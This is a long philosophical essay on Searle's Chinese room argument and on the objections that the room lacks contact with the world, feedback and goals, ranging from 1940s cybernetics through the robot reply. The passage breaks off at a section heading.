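# The Chinese Room and What It Lacks: Contact with the World, Feedback and Goals

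## The argument of 1980 and three things the room lacks

The Chinese room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He meant it to show that no computer understands a language merely because it runs the right program. In the thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by looking up the shapes he receives in an English rulebook, which lists the shapes to send back. His answers are perfect, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle argued that a computer does only what this man does.

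The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the argument with 27 commentaries. By 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes was defining cognitive science as the ongoing research project of refuting it. Many critics agree with Searle that something is wrong with the room but disagree with him about what. Some say the problem is that its symbols have no link to the things they stand for. Others point out that the room gets no corrective feedback from the consequences of its answers, or that nothing matters to it. The strength of these diagnoses depends on details of the set-up that short retellings tend to omit.

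### The hamburger and the three batches

Searle's first target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies it as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. In one example, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. Readers will conclude that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated. If he is delighted with it and tips the waitress well, they will conclude that he did. People work this out from what they know about restaurants. To produce the answers a person would give, Schank's program used a "script", a stored description of how things usually go in a restaurant.

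Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program thereby explains how people understand. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for testing hypotheses about the mind. He said that he was not attributing the strong claims to Schank, and that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's program. Schank used "understand" in a technical sense, meaning that his program could build a causal chain of concepts representing what happened in a story. Searle meant the ordinary sense, in which he understood English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. He held that the computer understood nothing in this sense.

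Searle proposed testing a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked the way the theory claims all minds work. So he imagined himself in the computer's place, as the operator of a locked room. People outside give the operator a large batch of Chinese writing, which to him is meaningless squiggles. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to symbols in the first. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back when he meets certain shapes in it. The rules are formal, by which Searle means only that the operator can identify the symbols by shape alone. Without the operator knowing it, the people outside call the first batch the script, the second the story and the third the questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

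As a control, they also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the normal way. After a while he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody who reads the Chinese answers can tell them from a native speaker's. From outside, the Chinese answers are as good as the English ones, but he understands only the English. To him the Chinese characters are just shapes.

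The arrangement had a precedent in the "paper machine" that Alan Turing described in 1948, a person who carries out a written program step by step. Turing wrote such a program for chess. The person following it does not need to know how to play, or even that the marks on the paper are moves in a game.

### Two arguments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the narrow argument, the one that stays inside the room, along these lines:

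1. If Strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to every system that runs it.
2. The operator could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So Strong AI is false.

The argument uses a counterexample against the first premise, which makes a claim about every system that runs the program. One system that runs it without understanding is therefore enough to refute the premise. Proposing a cleverer program does not help Searle's opponent, because a person could in principle follow any program's rules by the shapes of the symbols. The argument is open to challenge over the word "system", because Searle assumes that the operator is the system running the program, and a critic may deny that.

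The wider argument leaves the room behind. Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them; semantics means what the symbols mean. Searle put the argument in this form in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, that is, syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, that is, semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

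In a later paper, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle treated the conclusion as following directly from the claims that programs are formal and that minds have intrinsic content. The argument depends on premise 3, which the room is meant to support. In 1990 he added an axiom, that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else able to cause a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain.

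A common objection to premise 1 is that a running program is more than syntax, because a machine executing it is a physical process with effects, unlike a printout on a shelf. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax does not suffice for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe does not suffice for making a cake. The parody helps Searle more than it seems to, because carrying out the recipe with sand would not make a cake. Searle had already argued in 1980 that water pipes, or a roll of toilet paper and a pile of stones, could run any program, so whatever a particular machine contributes beyond the formal steps does not come from the program.

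The phrase "by itself" matters more for what came later. A critic can accept the conclusion as stated and still hold that a program together with something else would be enough for understanding. Searle would agree that some addition could be enough, since he thought that people are machines that understand. He and the critic would disagree about what must be added.

### Whose meaning is it?

Searle argues that the Chinese case lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief about hamburgers has this property, but he does not count a vague anxiety with no object as an intentional state.

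One early objection was that the slips in the room are good Chinese, so they mean something regardless of what the operator knows. Searle replied by distinguishing original intentionality (he called it "intrinsic") from derived intentionality. The Chinese word for hamburger is about hamburgers because people who read Chinese take it that way, whereas a hungry person's thought of a hamburger is about hamburgers without anyone interpreting it. When a computer prints "4" after someone types "2 plus 2", its output is like the written word, because the person at the keyboard supplies the meaning. In his reply to the commentators, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle held that every observer-relative ascription of intentionality depends on the intrinsic intentionality of some observer.

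Showing that the room's answers are meaningful to the people outside therefore doesn't rebut the argument, since everyone agrees that they are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He holds that all intentionality is derived, including ours, because talk of beliefs and desires is a tool for predicting what a system will do. If he is right, the argument can't contrast the room's derived intentionality with an original kind in us. Those who argue that the room lacks contact with the world, feedback and goals mostly keep some version of the distinction and look for what gives a symbol original intentionality.

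### The systems reply and the memorised rulebook

Defenders of the systems reply, which Searle associated with Berkeley, agree that the operator does not understand Chinese. They argue that he is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands.

Searle responded by having the operator memorise the rules and the stores of symbols, do the calculations in his head and walk out of the room. The whole system is now inside him, but he still does not know the Chinese for hamburger. Searle concluded that the system does not understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him. He confessed to some embarrassment at having to answer at all, since he found it hard to believe that a man who lacks understanding could gain it in conjunction with "bits of paper". When Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter reprinted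 the article in *The Mind's I*, they misquoted this as "a few slips of paper", though a rulebook good enough to let the operator pass for a native speaker would be far longer. After Searle complained in a 1982 review, Dennett admitted the misquotation in The New York Review of Books and denied that it was deliberate.

The memorising answer assumes that if a person cannot do something, nothing inside the person can do it. That principle looks false. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of modules in the brain that solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even in people who could not solve them on paper. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He suggested calling the man Mr. Hyde and the Chinese conversation he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese,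 but Jekyll may know it, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met".

Two other philosophers, David Cole and Ned Block, have compared the memorising operator to a case of multiple personality. Cole fills in the conversation, which Searle had only sketched. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers are not about the operator. His memories, opinions and tastes have no effect on them, and he contributes only industriousness. A program could even produce, alongside the Chinese answers, answers in Korean that describe a different life and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. Cole argues that if anybody understands, it is somebody other than the operator, with beliefs and desires that come from the program and its data.

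Searle anticipated the reply that one head could contain two subsystems, and he rejected it. He argued that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if taking in information, processing it and giving some out were enough for a mind, his stomach would have one, since we can describe digestion that way too. The physicist Roger Penrose, who agrees with Searle here, finds it very implausible that an understanding could be associated with a person's activity without involving that person's own consciousness.

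Searle does not seem able to get from "the operator does not understand" to "nothing here understands", whether or not the operator memorises the rules. But the systems reply seems to give no positive reason to think that anything does understand, apart from the good answers, and the two sides disagree about whether those are reason enough. Searle also seems right that the reply needs a principled way to avoid counting stomachs as things that understand. McCarthy's proviso leaves room for one without specifying it.

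### What the critics think is missing

Searle accepted that something about him must explain why he understands English but not Chinese, and he asked why a machine could not be given it. He answered that he understands because he is an organism with a certain biological structure, and that only something with the same causal powers could understand. He left it as an empirical question whether other materials could have those powers. His critics have proposed more specific candidates for what the room lacks.

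The isolation objection is that the room fails because its symbols have no causal link to what they stand for. The feedback objection is that it fails because the results of its answers never correct or change it. The goals objection is that it fails because it wants nothing and has nothing at stake in its answers. The room could have some of these things without the others. A camera wired to it would provide contact with the world but no correction. If a Chinese examiner marked its answers and the marks changed the rules, the room would have feedback, but its symbols would still have no link to the things they stand for, such as hamburgers. Neither change would obviously give the room goals.

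Each objection also comes in different strengths, which are easy to confuse. A critic may hold that a lack explains why this room fails to understand, that nothing with that lack could understand, or that supplying what is missing would be enough for understanding. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a lamp may be dark because it is unplugged, but some lamps run on batteries, and plugging this one in will not help if its bulb has also burned out.

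The operator has all three things the room is said to lack. He can see, he knows hamburgers from experience, he learns from his mistakes and he has goals of his own. But none of this affects the Chinese answers. He is therefore a counterexample to any claim that the mere presence of contact, feedback and goals somewhere in the room is enough for understanding Chinese. They would have to belong to, or at least act on, whatever produces the answers. For a defender of the systems reply, that means the whole system, or the second mind that Cole describes.

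The isolation objection, applied to hamburgers, is that no hamburger affects what the room does with the word for hamburger, except through the people who wrote the script and the story, who had presumably been to restaurants. A critic therefore has to explain why a link through other people's knowledge does not count, since most of us know about Napoleon only in this way. The usual answer is that we have direct contact with many other things, while the room has direct contact with nothing. That is enough to make isolation a plausible explanation of the room's failure to understand. Externalists, who hold that what a word or thought is about depends partly on causal links outside the head, go further and require some such link. The robot reply claims that supplying the link would be enough, so that a program running a robot that perceives and acts would understand.

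In Searle's story, the programmers "get so good at writing the programs", presumably by seeing which answers come out badly. That feedback goes to the programmers, who already know Chinese, and the rulebook improves because they rewrite it. But in a room that could hold an open conversation, someone might pass in a slip saying "No, that's wrong" in Chinese, and the rules might require the operator to record it. The feedback objection therefore clearly applies to the room that answers questions about hamburgers, but much less clearly to every room one could build.

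Anyone who claims that understanding requires feedback must say when the feedback is needed. A woman listening to the news on the radio understands it, even though nothing she does while listening will lead to her being corrected. If she needed correction at all, she needed it earlier, when she was learning the language. The claim that feedback is enough for understanding looks the weakest of all, at least to anyone who agrees with Searle that thermostats have no beliefs, since thermostats get feedback too.

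A bored translator can translate a menu without caring about any dish on it, so understanding a sentence cannot require a stake in that sentence. The goals objection must therefore make the stronger claim that something that never wanted anything could not understand anything. The room alone does not establish this, because it lacks contact with the world and correction as well as wants, and we cannot tell from this one case which lack prevents understanding. Nor is wanting enough for understanding Chinese, since the operator has plenty of wants and still does not understand it. If Cole is right about the second mind, it remains unclear whether that mind has desires or the answers merely express some.

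### A slip about a fire

The following example is invented, though two of the commentators of 1980 used something close to it. Someone writes "Your room is on fire" in Chinese on a slip of paper and pushes it under the door. The operator looks up the shapes and copies out the reply the rulebook prescribes, which is the Chinese for "Thank you, I am leaving at once, please call the fire brigade". The reply is sensible, but after sliding it under the door he stays in his chair.

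The man stays because he cannot read the fire warning on the slip. If it were in English, he would leave, because he knows what fire is, has burnt his fingers before and wants to live. Nothing connects any of this to the Chinese shapes. A phrasebook would supply the connection without giving him new senses, training or wishes, so the three lacks explain very little in the man's case.

The room is isolated from the world because its replies depend only on the slips it receives. Suppose a slip warns of a fire. The room sends out the same reply whether the warning is true or a prank. Now suppose there is a fire but no warning, and someone outside asks in Chinese whether all is well. The room sends out the Chinese for "Very well, thank you", even though the operator is already coughing.

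The reply also contained a promise to leave, and nobody left. The broken promise does not change the rulebook, so the same slip of paper will get the same reply next week. The lack of feedback explains why the reply is repeated, but not why the first answer was false, since creatures that learn very well also get things wrong the first time.

An engineer could repair both the lack of contact with the world and the lack of feedback. A smoke detector could send symbols into the room, so that answers about fire vary with fire, and the rules could change whenever an answer turns out false. The room could then report accurately that there is smoke at the door and that the temperature is sixty degrees and rising. But it would treat these reports no differently from reports on the price of hamburgers, because it still lacks goals, and nothing in the system makes a burning room worse than a quiet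 one. The engineer could add a rule that ranks burning last. Defenders of the goals objection would then have to explain why such a ranking does not amount to wanting anything, or accept that a goal is easy to install.

Whether the operator leaves the room or stays in his chair does not prove whether he understands the slip. If the rulebook told him in English to stand up and go out by the door when he saw certain shapes, he would leave every time the slip arrived, still without knowing what it meant. A paralysed man who reads Chinese would understand the slip but stay where he was.

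## Feedback, purpose and caring before the room, 1943 to 1979

Decades before Searle described his room, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer argued that people already knew how to build a goal into a machine (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* gave the example of a torpedo that seeks its target. They said the torpedo has a purpose of its own because signals from the target steer it. A gun may serve its owner's purposes, but reaching a goal is not part of how it works, since the owner can also fire it at random.

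According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried during the war to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that closes the gap between how things are and a goal.

### Purpose as the correction of error

In a feedback loop, the effects of a device's actions return to it as input and change what it does next. Positive feedback adds to the original signal, as in some amplifiers. Negative feedback counteracts an error, the difference between the present state and the goal.

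A room's owner wants it at 20 degrees. A heater on a fixed timer runs for an hour every morning and warms the room by three degrees. If the room starts at 17, it ends at 20, but if it starts at 21, it ends at 24, because the timer gets no information about the temperature. A thermostat set to 20 subtracts the room's temperature from 20. At 17 the difference is 3, so it turns the heat on, and at 21 the difference is −1, so it keeps the heat off.

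Negative feedback can also go wrong. Suppose a device can cool as well as heat, and every minute it changes the temperature by *k* times the error. This multiplies the error by 1 − *k* each minute. If *k* is 0.5, an error of 3 shrinks to 1.5 and then 0.75, and the temperature settles. If *k* is 2.5, the error goes from 3 to −4.5 to 6.75, so the temperature swings from 17 degrees to 24.5 and back to 13.25. It settles only when *k* is between 0 and 2. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this kind of failure, without the numbers, in a machine that chases a moving light. They noticed a very similar failure in patients with disease of the cerebellum. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

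They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time ..." with something else. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct using what it sees on the way. Even so, they thought reaching any goal requires some signal from the goal at some time.

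The three authors considered only inputs and outputs. They deliberately left out what an object is made of and how its parts are organised, which let them classify torpedoes and cats together. Their method could not settle the dispute over Searle's room, because the room's outputs look right and the dispute is about what goes on inside. It does make the feedback objection more exact. The room is like the heater on the timer, since it sends out whatever the rulebook prescribes and never receives an error signal. But the 1943 paper is an account of purpose, and a torpedo can have a purpose in this sense without understanding anything.

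The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition was too broad even as an account of purpose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues never define "correlation", and that two things are ordinarily correlated if they are related in some way. In that sense, almost anything that comes to rest has reached a goal. A clock whose spring gives out at ten past four has supplied its own energy and reached a definite position, so it would qualify. Rosenblueth and colleagues had excluded clocks because there is no final condition toward which a clock's movement "strives", but striving is what the definition was supposed to explain.

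Requiring negative feedback narrows the class of things that count as purposeful, though perhaps not enough. In Taylor's restatement of the requirement, the effects of an object's behaviour must act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. The Sun meets this requirement, because if fusion in its core speeds up, the core expands and cools, and fusion slows down again. Yet few people would say that the Sun is trying to shine steadily. Taylor also raised the opposite problem, that the requirement can exclude purposeful behaviour when the goal does not exist. A man groping in the dark for matches has a purpose even if there are no matches there to send him signals.

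Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their paper. They asked him to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. What important difference would it make whether a human driver or a set of sensors and controls steered it? Taylor answered that purpose involves belief and desire. The human driver wants the man dead and believes that this is the man. If he learned he was chasing a stranger, he would presumably brake. Rosenblueth and Wiener could say that this is just more behaviour, and that a better machine would brake too. That seems fair, but it means that one feedback loop isn't enough to determine the system's purpose. You also have to know what else the system would do, and why.

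### Turing on bodies, Dreyfus on needs

Alan Turing had considered giving a learning machine senses and a body in *Intelligent Machinery*, the 1948 report that also contains his paper machine. One could replace a man part by part with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, and let the result roam the countryside finding things out for itself. Turing thought this would probably work but was too slow and impractical, and the creature would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He preferred to start with a "brain" that had no body and try it on games, mathematics, codes and languages. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these because it is the most human, but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

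In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing suggested two ways to begin. One was to start with an abstract activity like chess. The other was to buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English as one teaches a child: "Things would be pointed out and named, etc." He recommended trying both. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* calls this one of the most breathtaking "etceteras" ever to come from a responsible pen. The "etc." does skip most of the problem, because a teacher who points at a hamburger is also pointing at something brown, something round and a meal, and pointing alone doesn't show which of these the word names.

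Turing cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and still got an education, to argue that a learner doesn't need a body. He concluded that eyes and legs matter little as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller could still feel, and her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. She also had bodily needs, such as thirst. Her case is good evidence that narrow contact with the world can be enough, but we can conclude very little from it about a learner with no contact at all.

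Turing wanted his "child machine" to learn partly from rewards and punishments. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely. This feedback would change the rules the machine follows, whereas a thermostat switches the heat on and off by a fixed rule.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who became Searle's colleague at Berkeley, made the case for needs. He had been criticising artificial intelligence since a 1965 report in which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that formal rules for handling symbols could not capture key features of human mental life. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972, reissued in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*), he traced much of the trouble to relevance. Any situation contains indefinitely many facts. A kitchen chair, for example, has a weight, a price, a maker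 and a distance from the Moon. A program could use a rule to pick out the facts that matter, but it would need another rule to determine when the first applies, and so on.

Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they never start from neutral facts. A tired person sees somewhere to sit, and a person with a light bulb to change sees something to stand on. Our needs, which are bodily to begin with, have already made some things stand out. He thought that giving a machine a goal would not have the same effect, because a programmed goal is a condition that someone spells out beforehand for the machine to check its results against. People often can't spell out what they need, and may find out only when they get it.

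If Dreyfus is right that people get their sense of relevance from their needs, that explains why a program without needs would get stuck. Searle grants that the room gives perfect answers but still denies that it understands them. So a machine that was good at picking out relevant facts would be evidence against Dreyfus but not against Searle. Dreyfus's argument also seems to have a gap, because a machine might get a sense of relevance without having needs, for instance from records of what people with needs paid attention to.

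### Why a reader has to give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland published *Understanding Natural Language* in 1979, a year before Searle's article. He asked what a system must be able to do to understand ordinary text. He proposed judging this by whether the system can use the text to answer the same questions that competent people could, which is also how Schank tested his program. He then described four "holisms", or ways in which the meaning of a part depends on a larger whole, each demanding more of the reader than the one before.

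The holism of intentional interpretation is the least demanding. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, explains it with Haugeland's example of an unfamiliar machine that is supposed to play chess. To convince a sceptic, you say what counts as the machine's inputs and outputs, supply a manual for translating the outputs into moves, and invite the sceptic to play against it. An output counts as a queen move only if the earlier outputs also make sense as moves, since they produced the position on the board.

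Common-sense holism arises because a language, unlike chess, has no fixed list of what may matter. Haugeland's example is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". Grammar allows either the coat or the tub to be wet. Readers decide which from what they know about raincoats, and the next sentence may require quite different knowledge.

Situation holism goes beyond single sentences. Haugeland tells a story about Khoja, who sees the moon at the bottom of a well and fetches a hook to pull it out. The hook catches on a rock. When he pulls it loose, he falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having returned it there. The story never mentions a reflection. To follow it, readers have to work out both what happened and what Khoja thinks happened.

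Haugeland called the last kind existential holism, in which the larger whole is the reader's own life. A friend of his kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She very sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded. A translator putting this story into German would have to choose between different words for the sheepishness of a simple person, a stupid one and a bashful one. Haugeland argued that only a translator who appreciates how embarrassing the incident was can choose correctly. He also argued that embarrassment makes sense only to a being with a sense of itself that is important to it and that an awkward moment can compromise.

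Haugeland used a fable from Aesop to illustrate what he thought caring adds. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites his animals and nearly ruins him. The farmer then brings the snake sweets and suggests that they are even and should be friends again. The snake sends him away, because he will never forget his son's death and it will never forget the loss of its tail. To see that the offer is hopeless, a reader must grasp that getting even does not make up for a dead son, and Haugeland thought that only someone with things to lose could grasp this. A reader who only counted the injuries would find the offer sensible.

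Haugeland thought that everyday talk, outside narrow domains like chess and airline reservations, is full of such cases, so he did not accept that engineers could treat them as literary extras and leave them until machines had mastered plain English. Schank's hamburger story seems to support him, since it depends on a customer's anger at being served something burnt. Haugeland therefore complained, in a line Lemelin quotes, that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He wrote that machines "at present" lack any personality, so he was not claiming that no machine could ever care.

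The argument is weakest where it infers caring from choosing the right word. A shameless translator who had learned when other people blush would also choose the German for "bashful". Lemelin accepts that language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, now appear to meet the demands of the first three holisms. When he asked ChatGPT about the raincoat, it answered that the coat was wet. He still denies that such systems understand. Drawing on Haugeland's later work on Heidegger, he holds that caring changes what all of these skills are, so a system that doesn't care isn't reading at all. This lets him keep the conclusion that understanding requires caring, but he can no longer use the translator as evidence for it if a system that cares about nothing can also choose the right word.

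The Chinese room raises the same difficulty. If Haugeland is right that nobody can answer questions about stories as well as a native speaker without caring, then the room Searle imagines is impossible, because it answers that well without caring about anything. If the room is possible, then answering well does not require caring, and Haugeland needs another reason to say that understanding requires it.

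### The thermostat with three beliefs

In the same year, McCarthy (1979) took the opposite view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, arguing that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He described a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and does nothing in between. He gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on.

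McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to explain a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. In general, he held that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and that doing so is worthwhile when it helps us predict or repair the machine. When his own house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether another mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck.

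Searle quoted the remark about thermostats in 1980 and asked his readers to think seriously about what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If the thermostat has beliefs, he said, then so do the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch, and "the mind is everywhere". In his view, a science of the mind should tell us how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and a theory that gives all of them beliefs cannot do that. He said openly that he was asserting, without argument, that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He treated this as a fact from which the study of the mind starts, and held that any theory that denies it is false.

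Searle's list goes further than McCarthy did. McCarthy wrote that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, though a car is more complicated than a thermostat. He also preferred the description that used the fewest beliefs, so a stone, which does nothing, would have none. On his view, then, not quite everything has a mind, but a stone lacks one because we gain nothing by ascribing one to it, which is a fact about us. Searle wanted the difference to lie in the things themselves. McCarthy's criteria do not provide such a difference, and he did not think they had to.

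The two men were closer on understanding than on belief. McCarthy thought we could ascribe a belief about cold to a thermostat without saying that it grasps the concept, because the words "too cold" belong to our language and not to the thermostat's. So even McCarthy, its most generous defender, saw no need to credit the thermostat with understanding, and Searle would not even grant it beliefs. Whoever is right about belief, the exchange does not support the idea that a feedback loop is enough for understanding. It also does not show that understanding is possible without feedback, and it does not cover machines like Turing's, whose rules change as they learn.

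A thermostat also cannot detect errors in its own readings. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees and its thermometer reads three degrees too low. When the room is at 20, the thermostat reads 17 and turns on the heat. When the room reaches 23, it reads 20, so the error it measures is zero and the heating stops. The feedback loop has worked correctly, but the room will stay too hot until someone who feels the heat turns down the dial.

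## The robot reply and Searle's answer, 1980 to 2002

Researchers at Yale, where Schank worked, suggested to Searle that a program might understand if it could sense and control as much as a person does. Searle called this the robot reply. The researchers imagined a robot with a computer inside it as its brain, a television camera to see with, and arms and legs to act with. The robot would do something very much like walking, hammering nails, eating and drinking. They said such a robot would really understand, unlike Schank's computer.

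The robot is no longer isolated, because what happens in front of the camera affects what the program does. Hammering a nail would also take some negative feedback, since the arm has to correct its aim. But Searle's report of the reply doesn't mention the robot learning or wanting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the robot learns as a child does, by seeing and doing. Searle would have answered both versions the same way, because he thought his objection held against any program, and a program can include rules for changing its own rules.

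Schank was more cautious than his Yale colleagues. In his commentary on Searle's article, he said that no program his group had written truly understood. He also doubted that a robot that functioned as if it were alive would be alive.

### What the reply concedes

Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has already given up Strong AI. If understanding also requires a camera and arms, running the program is not enough.

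William Smythe, a psychologist at Toronto who also commented in 1980, gave a reason to think that no program could supply what was missing. A user can connect a computer to its surroundings in any way without changing its computations. Suppose a program prints "low" whenever the number it receives falls below 10. Its output is about the cold if someone connects it to a thermometer, and about petrol if he connects it to a fuel gauge. The program takes the same steps in both cases, so those steps cannot determine what the output is about.

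Searle's point about the concession seems fair, because he treats inputs as symbols throughout, and so did the people he was arguing with. His wording does leave a little room for objection, since later in the article he describes Strong AI as the claim that a program "with the right input and output" is enough. If a hamburger in front of the camera counts as input, the robot's supporters have conceded very little.

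The concession does not weaken the isolation objection, because critics who hold it never thought a program was enough without a link to the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Tim Crane agrees in *The Mechanical Mind* that neither the operator nor the room alone can understand Chinese, and that thinking cannot simply be the handling of symbols. He adds that if the outside world has some effect on the room, its symbols might begin to have meaning. Searle needed a different argument to rule that out.

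### The operator in the robot

Searle again put the operator in the computer's place, this time inside the robot. The operator gets more Chinese symbols and more rules in English, and he works as before. He doesn't know that some of the symbols come from the robot's camera, or that some of those he hands back drive the motors in its arms and legs.

Suppose the camera faces a hamburger. A device turns the picture into a string of symbols, which reaches the operator on a paper tape. He looks up the string in the rulebook and feeds the string next to it into a slot. The robot's hand then closes around the hamburger. The operator has not seen a hamburger or tried to pick one up. Searle called himself the robot's homunculus, after the little man whom some theories of the mind place inside the head, but a homunculus who doesn't know what is going on.

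Searle concluded that the operator has no thoughts about hamburgers, which seems right. He also concluded that the robot has no intentional states at all, and that it moves about only because of its wiring and its program. Most of the critics attacked the step from the operator to the whole robot.

According to Dennett, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, the philosopher Lawrence Davis described an earlier robot with people inside it in a 1974 talk at MIT. An army of people runs the giant robot from offices connected by telephone lines, and together they carry out whatever some theory says pain consists in. If the theory is true, the robot is in real pain, though the staff are just doing their jobs. Many people will find this absurd, which helps Searle. But their reaction need not depend on what any of the staff feel, because with so many people inside, it is much less tempting to treat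 one person's state of mind as the robot's.

### Is the man the wrong link?

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who did much to develop the theory that thinking is computation, agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But in his 1980 commentary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, he argued that a computer with the right causal links to the world could have beliefs about it. He thought that links running through a man in the robot's head were the wrong kind, and that Searle had wrongly inferred from their failure that no links would succeed. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew what the right links were.

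Searle answered in *Intrinsic Intentionality*, his reply to the commentators. He argued that even if something connects the symbol for egg foo yung to egg foo yung, the man in the room cannot tell that this is what the symbol means unless he is aware of the connection. But that awareness is already about something, so it cannot help explain how anything comes to be about anything. Searle argued that the link adds no meaning unless it teaches the operator what the symbol means, and in that case the meaning comes from what he has learned, which is something more than the link and the symbol.

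This argument works against Fodor only if it is the operator who must grasp the meaning. Fodor's claim was about the robot, and in his view a state can be about egg foo yung because of a causal link that nobody notices. Searle's own account of vision includes such links. When he sees a tree, light from the tree strikes his eyes and sets off a series of neuron firings, and he doesn't need to be aware of either to see the tree.

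Searle would say that the neurons matter here, not the tree. He thought he could have the same visual experience if he were hallucinating or were a brain in a vat. The tree's presence determines only whether he is really seeing one. If he is right, no link to the outside world could give a robot's symbols their content, but externalists disagree, and the operator's case does not settle the dispute. Searle's complaint that Fodor could not say which link he had in mind was stronger. If Fodor could dismiss every counterexample as the wrong link, nobody could test his view until he said what the right one was.

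In his commentary, Haugeland imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a thin coating that prevents them from firing. A demon who understands only English stimulates the neurons as if they had fired, and she goes on understanding Chinese. Haugeland took this to show that her neurons did not need the right causal powers, since the demon supplied them. Searle replied that her neurons still had the right causal powers and just needed some help. He added that if the demon reproduced the right causes, the demon would also reproduce the intentionality.

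So Searle accepted that someone who knows no Chinese can be a link in the process without preventing an understanding of Chinese. That counts against Fodor's idea that a man in the middle is always the wrong link. It counts more heavily against Searle's use of the robot, because the demon's ignorance doesn't show whether the woman understands. Searle could point out that she has neurons and the robot does not, but then his argument relies on a view about what brains can do, and the man in the robot adds nothing to it.

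By 1991 Fodor had largely abandoned his earlier reply. In *Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room*, he argued that the operator does not run the program. On his new definition, a machine runs a program only if each symbol directly causes its effect, with no person in between. The room would then not show whether a machine that did run a Chinese speaker's program would understand Chinese. Searle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, called this perhaps the most desperate of the "zillions" of criticisms and said that Fodor gave no argument for it.

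Fodor's definition has the awkward implication that a person working through Turing's chess program on paper would not be running it, even if every move matched a computer's. In 1980, Smythe had offered a better reason for distinguishing the person from the computer. A person follows a written rule by reading and understanding it, whereas a circuit just does what the rule describes. Smythe argued that if a person could carry out the steps as a circuit does, he would no longer be able to report that nothing in the system understood. This makes the operator's report less reliable, but it gives us no reason to think that the circuit understands Chinese.

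### What Sloman, Croucher and McCarthy required

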